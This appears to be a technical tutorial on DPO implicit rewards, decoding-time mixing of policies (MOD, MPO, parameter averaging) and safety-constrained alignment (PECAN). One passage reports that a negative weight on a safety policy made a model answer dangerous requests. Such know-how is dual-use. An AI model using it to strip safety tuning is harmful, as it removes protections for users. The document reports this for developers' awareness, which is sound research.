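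RM-Bench measures this bias by rewriting each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. The table shows accuracy when the better response is more elaborate, when the styles match, and when the worse response is more elaborate.

| Scorer | Better response more elaborate | Same style | Worse response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
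| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (DPO) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (explicit) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |

The Tülu model strongly favours long, formatted responses, while SOLAR slightly favours shorter, plainer ones. The two models are almost equally accurate when the responses being compared match in style, so average accuracy on ordinary test pairs would not show this difference. Explicit reward models also favour elaborate responses. Skywork had the best overall accuracy in the benchmark but was less accurate than random guessing when the worse response was the more elaborate one.

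Bias of this kind affects the size of reward gaps as well as their order. *Reward Auditor* converts each gap into a predicted preference probability and tests whether this probability falls when the prompt or the responses change in form. Among 26 scorers tested on chat, Tülu 2 DPO 13B was one of four with no significant fall under any of ten changes. SOLAR's predicted probabilities fell significantly under all five changes to the responses, most when the responses became longer or gained Markdown formatting. These results measure the stability of the predictions but not their calibration, which is how well the original probabilities matched judges' choices.

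This instability seems to carry over to policies. In the paper, policies were trained with ten of the scorers, once on clean data and once with altered prompts and responses. The less stable a scorer was, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Five of the ten scorers were stable and five were unstable, and choosing from the two ends probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be in a random sample.

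### Choosing between the two

An explicit reward model is the safer choice when new responses cover familiar subjects in unfamiliar words. This happens whenever a policy changes during training, because its style moves away from the responses the judges saw. It also happens with translated responses and with prompts that ask for a particular style. The advantage depends on the network representing similar meanings similarly, which the theorem assumes and the experiments support for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

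An implicit reward is more attractive when the exact reference model is available and the responses come from a new domain, though the evidence on new domains is mixed and may partly reflect cues in the test sets. It may also be the only option for a developer who has a DPO policy but not the preference data used to train it. Scoring requires both the policy and the reference model, but Lambert and colleagues point out that the two can run one after the other to save memory.

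It is unclear how the balance changes in much larger models, since the largest model in these like-for-like comparisons had 13 billion parameters. A developer can easily test a particular model by having another language model reword some of the responses without changing their meaning, then checking whether the implicit rewards still rank the responses in the same order. If the rewording also lengthens one response at a time, the test shows whether the scorer favours longer or shorter responses.

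## Combining separately trained policies when generating text

A developer with a helpfulness policy and a safety policy can pursue both goals without further training by combining the policies' log-ratios during generation. In theory, this gives the same policy that RLHF would produce from a weighted sum of the two rewards. In practice, language models write one token at a time, and combining the policies token by token gives a somewhat different result.

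### The product rule

Suppose each policy π_i is optimal for its own reward r_i, and all of them share a reference model and a KL strength β. Each reward then equals β log(π_i/π_ref) plus β log Z_i(x), as before. Substituting the weighted sum of these rewards into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_w(y|x) = C(x) · π_ref(y|x) · ∏ (π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(w_i)

The factor C(x) contains all the normalising constants. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the products are rescaled to sum to one.

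The table applies the rule to the running example, with two choices of weights on helpfulness and safety.

| Policy | A: no warning | B: warning | C: refuses | Average helpfulness | Average safety | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.901 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.071 | 1.139 | 0.446 | 0.109 |
| Safety only | 0.152 | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.462 | 1.512 | 0.318 |
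| Weights (1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.739 | 1.109 | 0.057 |
| Weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.414 | 0.351 | 0.234 | 0.818 | 0.975 | 0.015 |

With weights (1, 1), B is the most likely response, although the helpfulness policy favours A and the safety policy favours C. Multiplication heavily penalises any response that either policy has made much less likely, and only B avoids this. Choosing one of the two policies at random for each response would give B a probability of only 0.289.

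With weights (0.5, 0.5), A is again the most likely. The two objectives still count equally, but halving both weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the higher probability that the reference model gives A matters more. The KL divergence from the reference falls from 0.057 to 0.015. In general, when n equally weighted objectives have weights that sum to one, each has only 1/n of its original effect. These reduced effects add up to the original one if the policies are identical, but partly cancel if the policies conflict, which keeps the combined policy close to the reference.

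Weights that sum to one are popular because they make the reference model unnecessary. The reference model's exponent in the product is one minus the sum of the weights, so it becomes zero and leaves π_w ∝ ∏ π_i^(w_i). This policy also has the lowest weighted average KL divergence from the component policies. A developer who wants to optimise the combined reward more strongly can raise all the weights in proportion, but must then run the reference model too.

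If the policies have different KL strengths β_i, the exponents become w_i β_i/β, where β is the strength intended for the combined policy.

### What the log-ratio of a single token measures

As noted earlier, a response's implicit reward is a sum of one term per token:

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t β log(π(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t))

Here s_t is the prompt together with the text written before token t. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a follow-up to the original DPO paper, derive what each term means for an optimal policy:

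β log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

r_t is any reward given for the token itself, and V(s) is the soft value from the earlier section, taken over the possible continuations of an unfinished text. If judges assess only complete responses, r_t is zero until the last token, and every earlier term is the change in V from adding that token. When the terms are summed, the intermediate values cancel, leaving r(x,y) − V(x), where V(x) is β log Z(x).

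In a tiny example language, a text starts with a or b. After b the text ends, and after a it continues with c or d. The reference model chooses evenly at both points. Policy 1, trained at β = 1, also chooses evenly between a and b, but after a it writes c with probability 0.9. Its log-ratio is 0 for a, 0.588 for c and −1.609 for d. The zero for a means that the possible continuations after a, taken together, are worth as much as b, mostly because of c, even though not every text starting with a is as good as b.

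Rafailov and colleagues checked whether real token terms identify the important words. They took a summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and turned the entry-level position into a management one. A DPO policy's log-ratios changed mainly at the false words. This is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative observation from a few examples. DPO's training signal covers only whole responses, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and the preferences fit many divisions of the reward among tokens, as the earlier section explained. Any particular division therefore comes from generalisation across examples. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses DPO to estimate each token's contribution, but assumes that the response's reward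 is a linear combination of token rewards.

### Mixing tokens is not the same as mixing responses

To sample from the product rule exactly, a program would have to compute the product for every possible response. It can approximate this by applying the rule one token at a time. At each step, it raises each policy's next-token probabilities to that policy's weight, multiplies them across policies, rescales the products to sum to one, and samples a token.

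The tiny language shows how this goes wrong. Suppose each policy has weight 0.5, and policy 2 also starts with a or b with equal probability but writes d after a with probability 0.9.

| Text | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Exact mixture | Token-by-token mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The exact mixture starts with *a* 37.5% of the time and the token-by-token mixture 50% of the time. Each policy gives *a* the same probability as *b* because, under that policy, *a* is usually followed by its preferred continuation. The mixture cannot follow *a* with both preferred continuations, so it splits evenly between *c* and *d*, each of which is very unlikely under one of the policies. The two policies have identical probabilities for the first token, so the conflict over what follows *a* cannot be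 detected from those probabilities.

The exact rule for the next token needs one more factor. When the weights sum to one, it is

π_w(s | text so far) ∝ A(s) · ∏ π_i(s | text so far)^(w_i)

where A(s) is the sum of ∏ π_i^(w_i) over every way of finishing the text after token s. A(s) is one if the policies agree about what follows and shrinks as they disagree. In the example it is 0.6 after a and 1 after b. Token-by-token mixing leaves this factor out, so it too often enters passages that the policies would continue in conflicting ways.

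This could matter for safety. Suppose b is a short refusal and a is the opening of an answer, which the helpfulness policy continues with instructions and the safety policy continues with warnings. Token-by-token mixing then starts to answer more often than the exact mixture would. Two policies may well agree more on refusals than on long answers, because refusals tend to be short and formulaic, but none of the studies below measured this.

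Larger weights can also cause the opposite error. With weights (1, 1), the missing factor after a is 0.36 if the policies disagree as above, but 1.64 if both write c with probability 0.9. In the second case, token-by-token mixing starts with a too rarely because it doesn't account for how strongly the two rewards reinforce each other later.

A partial correction takes little extra computation, because the program already adds up the products over the whole vocabulary at each step to rescale them. Multiplying these sums along a response gives the ratio between its exact and token-by-token probabilities, up to a constant. In the example, the result is 0.6 for both texts that start with a, and 1 for b. A developer can sample many responses and choose among them in proportion to these results. For long texts, however, the results vary so much that a few responses dominate the choice. If the sums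 average 0.99 per token in one 500-token response and 0.98 in another, the first gets about 160 times as much weight.

### Multi-Objective Decoding

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned the product rule into a practical algorithm, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). At each step, every policy computes log-probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text so far. MOD multiplies each policy's log-probabilities by that policy's weight, adds the results for each token across policies, and appends the token with the highest total.

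The full algorithm uses beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts and extends all of them. It scores each text by the product of the policies' probabilities for everything written so far, without rescaling at each step. With enough beams, it therefore finds the response most likely under the exact mixture, but a single beam may miss it. For example, if every model in the tiny language started with "a" 60% of the time, one beam would choose "a" and end with a score of 0.18, while two beams would also keep "b", which scores 0.40.

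Using more beams can make results worse with real policies. Rafailov and colleagues searched for likely responses under a single DPO policy that summarised Reddit posts. Five beams raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, but more beams made the summaries extremely long and lowered the win rate. They regard the length as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward. Shi and colleagues used one beam in their main experiments, which avoids this problem but loses most of the protection against choosing a bad opening.

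#### What the guarantee covers

MOD picks one response instead of sampling, so its guarantee concerns that response. The main theorem states that the response with the highest product is the most likely one under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. With weights (1, 1) in the running example, B and C both have a combined reward of 2.079, and A has 1.386. B has the highest product because it is likelier than C under the reference model. The developer cannot set the threshold, because it is the weighted reward of the winning response. The theorem also assumes optimal component policies and a search over complete responses. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token may make the results worse.

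The theory extends to penalties other than the usual KL divergence, each with a different way of averaging. For policies trained with the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions, MOD uses a weighted harmonic mean of their probabilities.

A penalty of this type is necessary. Shi and colleagues prove that if the penalty's slope stays finite as a response's probability approaches zero, no algorithm that uses only the policies can always find a good compromise. Without any penalty, the helpfulness policy in the running example would always answer A and the safety policy would always answer C, so neither policy would show that B serves both goals fairly well.

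#### Results

MOD's best-known result is a 12.8% improvement in average reward over weight averaging, which merges the parameters of several networks into one. The policies were based on LLaMA-2-7B and trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour using explicit reward models and reinforcement learning, not DPO. With equal weights on the three objectives, MOD's average reward was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for weight averaging. The percentage means little because these scores have no natural zero. Adding one to every score would leave the policies unchanged but reduce the improvement to 3.6%.

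MOD scored higher than weight averaging at seven of the ten weightings that mixed all three goals. Its largest lead was 0.17, at weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Weight averaging did better at the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. MOD did worse than retraining on the weighted reward when balancing harmlessness against humour.

The tests with DPO policies are more relevant to implicit rewards. In one, Shi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 10,000 pairs from the BeaverTails safety dataset, once with labels for the better answer and once for the safer one. MOD generally gave better trade-offs than weight averaging, but slightly worse ones than a method that retrains the model for each weighting. In another test, they trained Mistral-7B separately for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and stopped training early to see how well MOD works with suboptimal policies.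 The table shows scores averaged over five qualities, with equal weights on the three policies.

| Penalty used in training | MOD | Weight averaging | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 59.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 59.4 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 56.9 |

MOD beat weight averaging in every comparison, but it beat the best single policy only twice, both times by less than one point. For ordinary DPO, this is a modest gain given that MOD had to run three models.

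Shi and colleagues also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter DPO models. They reported improvements of 7.9–33.3% over the coding model alone on coding, mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | General reasoning | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu-2-7B | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Tülu-2-HH-13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
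| Tülu-2-Ultra-13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| MOD, weights (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

The combination beats all three models on general reasoning and coding, but it is worse at mathematics than either of the two larger models. This experiment is also further from the theory because the models differ in size, so they cannot share a reference model. In addition, the coding model was trained on examples rather than preferences, so its log-ratio does not necessarily reflect anyone's judgement.

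Weights can also be negative. With weight 4 on the policy for better answers and −3 on the one for safer answers, the harmlessness score in the BeaverTails experiment fell from −8.26 to −13.78, and the model answered dangerous requests. Averaging the policies' parameters with the same weights produced only a repeated word. Shi and colleagues conclude that people can obtain unsafe behaviour without training an unsafe model, because the safety policy already contains the necessary information. Developers who release a safety policy's parameters should take this into account.

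### Learning the weights

In MOD, the user chooses the weights. Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO; Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) can calculate them. It is designed for cases in which groups of people have different preferences and the developer wants to serve the worst-off group as well as possible.

The method first replaces each reward with the corresponding implicit reward. It then looks for the policy whose lowest score on any objective, after the KL penalty, is as high as possible. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is again a product of the policies, π* ∝ ∏ π_k^(λ_k), with weights that sum to one and minimise the average over prompts of

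log Σ_y ∏ π_k(y|x)^(λ_k)

The sum inside the logarithm measures how much the policies overlap, and it equals one if they are identical. A policy's score on objective k, after the penalty, is −β times its KL divergence from π_k. MPO therefore minimises the policy's largest KL divergence from any component policy. In the running example, the weights are 0.496 on helpfulness and 0.504 on safety, and the resulting policy has the same KL divergence from both component policies.

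These weights reflect where the policies lie relative to one another, not how much each goal matters, so a harmlessness policy doesn't get more weight because harm is serious. A policy that moved far from the reference can pull the result towards itself, even if it moved that far only because it was trained for longer.

The algorithm starts with equal weights, then repeatedly draws a prompt, samples several responses from the reference model, and shifts weight towards the policies that increase the overlap least. Each update multiplies the weights by exponential factors and rescales them, so they stay positive and sum to one. No language model has to be trained. Wang and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the ideal one. The number of responses per prompt needed to keep this divergence below δ grows as 1/δ², and they used 40 per prompt.

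The published pseudocode omits a division that the paper's equation requires, apparently by mistake. Because the responses come from the reference model, each product of probabilities must be divided by the response's reference probability. In the running example, omitting this division would change the weight on helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.24. The code behind the experiments may be correct, but the equation is safer to implement than the pseudocode.

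For the first test, Wang and colleagues trained two DPO policies from Llama-3.2-3B, one for positive film reviews and one for short ones. MPO gave the positive policy a weight of 0.386. On the max-min objective, this weighting beat six evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 and a single policy trained on both datasets together.

A larger test used Qwen2.5-7B and policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the reference model, and the table gives the win rates, excluding ties. MaxMin-RLHF uses reinforcement learning for a similar worst-case goal.

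| KL strength | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | Weight averaging | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% | 53.5% |
| β = 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% | 50.7% |
| β = 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% | 51.2% |
| β = 0.5 | Weight averaging | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| β = 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
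| β = 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 55.0% |

MPO is designed to achieve the highest minimum, and it does so in both settings. At β = 0.1, however, it leads by only 1.5 points, its answers are judged less helpful than the reference model's, and weight averaging has a better average. The result at β = 0.5 is more convincing. But weight averaging used equal weights throughout, so the comparison does not show how much of MPO's advantage comes from learning the weights and how much from mixing probabilities.

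MPO's humour win rate at β = 0.1 suggests that the judges were noisy. MPO gave the humour policy almost no weight, so its output came almost entirely from policies that won 39.1% and 46.3% of the time on humour, yet the mixture won 54.1% of the time.

### Averaging parameters instead of probabilities

Weight averaging combines the networks before any text is generated. If θ_i are the parameters of policy i, the merged network has parameters Σ λ_i θ_i and runs as a single model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed it as a cheap way to trade off several rewards. (The "weights" in its name are the network's parameters, not the importance of the goals.)

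The product rule does not imply that averaging parameters should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues hypothesise that the merged network scores at least as well on every reward as the corresponding average of the original networks' scores, and that varying λ traces the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting when the networks' parameters stay close together. All the networks must therefore start from the same pretrained model, and averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

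Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning on pairs of reward models. In news summarisation, the merged networks' rewards lay above the straight line between those of the two original networks, and their trade-offs resembled those from retraining at each weighting. They measured the area between each set of trade-offs and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. With only two training runs, weight averaging came close to retraining on both datasets, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on news and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

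Shi and colleagues show why averaging the parameters of separately trained policies is not guaranteed to give the optimal policy for a combination of rewards. They construct a two-layer network in which each policy uses its own unit. Averaging scales a policy's contribution in both layers, so a policy with weight 1/2 contributes only a quarter of its original score. For some combinations of three rewards, no average of the parameters gives the optimal policy. If the policies differ only in their final linear layer, averaging parameters gives the same result as adding weighted log-probabilities. Fine-tuned networks lie between these cases, which may explain why parameter averaging often works but is not reliable.

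They also reversed the signs of two sets of parameters in the last layers of one model. The reversals cancel out, so the model's output did not change, but averaging it with another model then worked noticeably worse. This mainly confirms that the models need a common starting point, since ordinary fine-tuning would not flip the signs.

*Merge and Guide* (2025) combines the two approaches. It first merges the networks' parameters and then uses a guidance model to adjust the merged network's next-token scores as it generates text.

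### Rescaling a log-ratio or moving it to another model

The product rule is also useful with a single policy. Raising its ratio to the reference model to a power gives

π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(β/β′)

which, after rescaling, is the optimal policy for the same reward at a new KL strength β′. Squaring the helpfulness policy's ratios in the running example raises the probability of A from 0.714 to 0.851, exactly what training at β = 0.5 would give. Taking their square roots lowers it to 0.616, the value for β = 2.

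*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) builds on this result. Its method, DeRa, applies the power to next-token probabilities, so, like any other token-by-token mixture, it does not exactly match the intended distribution over whole responses. A developer can use DeRa to try many KL strengths with one trained policy, then retrain only at the most promising one. The strength can also vary by user or prompt.

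A log-ratio from one model can also steer another. In emulated fine-tuning and the closely related proxy tuning, a developer fine-tunes a small model, then multiplies a larger model's next-token probabilities by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after tuning to those before. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the logarithm of this ratio as the token term described earlier, which measures how much a token improves the expected outcome.

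For example, suppose a larger model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying these by the helpfulness ratios and rescaling gives 0.381, 0.476 and 0.143, the same policy that training the larger model on this reward at β = 1 would produce. The match is exact for whole responses with the true reward. In practice, the small policy's ratio has to score text unlike its own. Applying the ratio token by token also relies on estimates of future reward that assume the small model will write the rest of the response, when the larger model will write it.

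Shi and colleagues extend the idea to several objectives. The developer tunes one small model per objective and multiplies their probabilities together, each raised to the power of its chosen weight, with the weights summing to one. The developer then divides the result by the untuned small model's probabilities and multiplies it by the large model's. All the preferences come from the small models, so the large model needs no tuning.

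### Costs and newer alternatives

The main reason to combine policies after training is that it requires fewer training runs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that retraining requires a run for every combination of weights that users may want, while MOD and rewarded soups require one for every objective. The paper instead trains a single model that receives the weights as part of its input.

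| Method | Training runs | Model passes per token | What new weights require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the weighted reward | One per weighting | One | Another run |
| Mixing next-token probabilities | One per objective | One per policy | Changing the numbers |
| Averaging parameters | One per objective | One | Merging the networks again |
| One model that receives the weights | One in total | One | Changing the input |

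Mixing probabilities moves much of the computation from training to text generation. Three policies require three model passes for every token, and a fourth for the reference model if the weights don't sum to one. At two bytes per parameter, three separate 7-billion-parameter policies also take up 42 gigabytes of memory. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory considerably, because the policies can share the original network, but each policy still needs its own pass. With MPO, adding an objective also requires recalculating all the weights.

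The policies must also use the same tokeniser, the component that divides text into tokens. Otherwise, their next-token probabilities refer to different pieces of text and cannot be multiplied. Policies trained from one reference model already share a tokeniser, so this requirement mainly matters when combining models from different developers.

Weights can be hard to choose even when users can change them freely. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, note that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may be surprised by how a model with weights (0.75, 0.25) behaves. Their method, PALM, offers a small set of policies instead. A policy optimised for one set of weights is often nearly optimal for similar ones, so PALM lays a grid over the possible weights, obtains a new policy only where the existing ones may not be good enough,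 and then removes redundant policies.

Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains a nearly optimal policy for every weighting and that its size has an upper limit. The limit is loose, allowing about 280 policies for two objectives when both of PALM's tolerance settings are 0.1, far more than anyone would want to compare. In their experiments, which included policies obtained by decoding-time mixing, PALM's sets generally came closer to the optimum than sets of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. Someone still has to inspect the policies and pick one, unless a requirement such as a minimum level of safety determines the weight.

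## Meeting a safety constraint with implicit rewards

A developer can state how much safer than the reference model the new policy must be, then calculate the safety weight λ that achieves this, instead of choosing λ directly. Huang and colleagues show that the calculation needs only scored samples from the reference model, so it can be done before training the new policy. One version of their method, MoCAN, scores the samples with explicit reward and safety models, while the other, PECAN, uses the log-ratios of a helpfulness policy and a safety policy trained with DPO.

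### Turning a requirement into a price

A policy's surplus is the amount by which it beats the required safety margin b, and it is negative if the policy falls short:

surplus = E_π[g] − E_π_ref[g] − b

Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for constrained optimisation, replaces the requirement with a price. It multiplies the surplus by a dual variable λ, which cannot be negative, and adds the result to the objective:

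L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ (E_π[g] − E_π_ref[g] − b)

For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises L is the optimal policy for the reward r + λg, because E_π_ref[g] and b do not depend on π. The value of L at this policy is the dual function, D(λ).

For each λ, D(λ) is an upper limit on the objective value that a policy can achieve while meeting the margin. A policy that meets the margin has a surplus of zero or more, so its L is at least as high as its objective value, and D(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies. Under strong duality, the lowest of these limits equals the constrained optimum. Strong duality holds here because the objective is concave in the policy's probabilities, the constraint is linear, and Huang and colleagues assume that at least one policy has a positive surplus. In the running example, this assumption fails for margins of 1.248 or more, because the largest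 possible improvement in average safety is 1.248, which a policy achieves by always refusing.

The slope of D at λ equals the surplus of the optimal policy for r + λg. If λ is too low, the policy falls short of the margin, so the slope is negative. At the minimum, the surplus is zero and the policy meets the margin exactly. If the surplus is already positive at λ = 0, the optimal policy for r alone satisfies the constraint, and the right λ is zero.

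The table shows this for the running example with β = 1 and a margin of zero, which requires the new policy to be at least as safe as the reference model.

| λ | A: no warning | B: warning | C: refuses | Surplus | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.071 | −0.386 | 1.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.319 | 0.150 | −0.078 | 0.910 |
| 0.61 | 0.487 | 0.340 | 0.173 | 0 | 0.906 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.277 | 0.960 |
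| 2 | 0.082 | 0.393 | 0.525 | 0.805 | 1.531 |

Maximising helpfulness alone lowers average safety by 0.386, and λ = 1 raises it by 0.277. The minimum of D lies between them, at λ = 0.61. The policy at that value has an average helpfulness of 0.910, only slightly above the reference model's 0.901, because helpfulness and safety conflict strongly in this example.

The right λ is also the rate at which tightening the safety constraint lowers the best achievable value of the objective. At a margin of zero, raising b by 0.01 lowers that value by about 0.0061, which is λ times the increase. Economists call this rate a shadow price.

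### Finding λ from stored samples

D(λ) is a maximum over all policies, so computing it would seem to require training a policy for every λ. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, which is expensive and can be unstable. But the optimal policy's reward minus its KL penalty is β log Z(x), as the running example showed earlier. Using r + λ(g − E_π_ref[g] − b) as the reward therefore gives the dual function directly:

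D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref} exp( (r(x,y) + λ(g(x,y) − E_π_ref[g] − b)) / β ) ]

The inner average is over the reference model's responses to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. The only policy in the formula is the reference model, so a developer can sample several responses from it for each prompt, score them once and store the scores. For any trial λ, each stored response gets a weight proportional to exp((r + λg)/β), with the weights for each prompt summing to one. The weighted average of the safety scores then estimates the safety of the corresponding policy without training it. The developer can reuse the same scores to try another margin or another β.

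D is convex, so a search that keeps lowering D cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. Its curvature is the variance of safety among the optimal policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Huang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves λ in the direction that lowers D and resets it to zero if it becomes negative. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the same closed form for an absolute cost limit. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so the paper's method, LARA, can find λ by binary search.

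Binary search also avoids the need to choose a step size. The step that Huang and colleagues recommend, β/G, assumes that the curvature cannot exceed G/β, where G is the largest absolute safety score. But the curvature is a variance divided by β, and that variance can be as large as G², so the limit should be G²/β. The recommended step may therefore be too large when G exceeds one.

#### How many samples the search needs

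In Huang and colleagues' data, λ stabilised with about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. The number of responses per prompt mattered more, and with fewer than about 100, λ was too high, especially for large margins.

The running example shows why. Suppose a developer has many prompts like this one but only two stored responses to each. For a quarter of the prompts, both responses are A, and no reweighting can make that pair safer. At λ = 1, the estimated improvement in safety is therefore 0.139, half the true figure of 0.277. A margin of 0.277 appears to need λ = 1.50, which actually improves safety by 0.587 and makes the policy refuse 40% of the time, compared with 27% at λ = 1. A margin of 0.5 appears impossible, although λ = 1.35 would achieve it. Having too few responses leads to a policy that is safer than the developer asked for but less helpful.

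A small β makes the problem worse. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so one or two stored responses per prompt can determine the whole estimate.

For LARA, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the error in λ shrinks as both the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt grow. The bound is too loose to use for choosing a sample size. If β is 1, rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 1, reducing the bound's term for responses per prompt to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses to each prompt. It is more practical to repeat the search with half the stored responses and check whether λ changes. The paper also suggests resampling the prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, in case deployment prompts differ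 from the sampled ones.

### Why the constraint has to be a margin

The implicit safety reward is lower than the true one by β log Z_g(x), where Z_g is the safety policy's normalising constant. In the example, this shift is 1.194. The table shows its effect on the two kinds of constraint under the policy for λ = 1.

| | True safety score | Implicit safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the new policy | 1.109 | −0.085 |
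| Average for the reference model | 0.832 | −0.362 |
| Difference | 0.277 | 0.277 |

If the developer required an average safety of at least 1, the policy would meet the requirement on the true scores but not on the implicit ones. The difference between the policy's average and the reference model's is the same on both scales, because the shift depends only on the prompt and both models answer the same prompts. If the two averages came from different prompts, the shifts would generally not cancel.

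A developer who needs an absolute level of safety can still use implicit rewards by converting that level into a margin over the reference model: the required level minus the reference model's average safety. Measuring that average requires a scale with a meaningful zero, but only the reference model's responses need to be scored on it.

The last row of the table also shows what PECAN has to measure. The reference model's average implicit reward is −βd, where

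d = D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_g) = E_π_ref[ log(π_ref(y|x)/π_g(y|x)) ]

and π_g is the safety policy. This KL divergence takes its average over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in the training objective takes it over the new policy's. The developer already has samples from the reference model, so estimating d needs no further text generation. In the example, d is 0.362.

### PECAN step by step

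PECAN needs a dataset in which judges have compared each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. The steps for one safety constraint are:

1. Train a helpfulness policy π_r and a safety policy π_g with DPO, both from the same reference model and with the same β.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the reference model, and record each response's log-probability under all three models.
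3. Average log π_ref − log π_g over these responses to estimate d.
4. Find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref} exp( log(π_r/π_ref) + λ(log(π_g/π_ref) + d − b/β) ) ].
5. Score both responses in each training pair with s = β log(π_r/π_ref) + λβ log(π_g/π_ref), and draw a new label that prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(s(x,y₁) − s(x,y₂)).
6. Train the reference model with DPO on the new labels.

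#### Where the normalising constants go

Step 4 replaces both true rewards with implicit ones, which leaves out the terms log Z_r(x) and log Z_g(x). Huang and colleagues show in an appendix that neither omission changes the best λ.

The helpfulness constant, log Z_r(x), is the same for every response to a prompt, so it comes out of the inner average as a separate term that does not contain λ. Leaving it out therefore lowers the curve by the same amount at every λ and does not move the minimum. In the example, PECAN's curve is 1.030 below D everywhere. It is 0 at λ = 0, −0.124 at λ = 0.61 and −0.070 at λ = 1.

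The safety constant does multiply λ, but it appears twice: once in the safety score g(x,y), and once in the reference model's average safety. For each prompt, this leaves

λ ( log Z_g(x) − average of log Z_g over all prompts )

which need not be zero for any particular prompt but is zero on average. For example, if two equally common prompts have log Z_g of 1.2 and 0.4, the remainders are 0.4λ and −0.4λ.

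In step 5, both constants cancel separately for each pair, because the two responses answer the same prompt.

#### The new labels and the final training run

With λ = 0.61 in the example, step 5 labels B as better than A with probability 54%, A as better than C with 53%, and B as better than C with 57%. Drawing one label for each pair discards most of this information and brings back the problem from the section on the five premises, where DPO keeps widening the gap for a pair with a single label. Because the developer knows the probability behind each label here, they could average the DPO loss over both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. This would give the same target on average, with a finite gap for every pair.

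PECAN's target policy is the product of the component policies with weights 1 and λ. A developer could therefore skip steps 5 and 6 and mix the policies during generation, but would then have to run all three models and accept the errors of token-by-token mixing.

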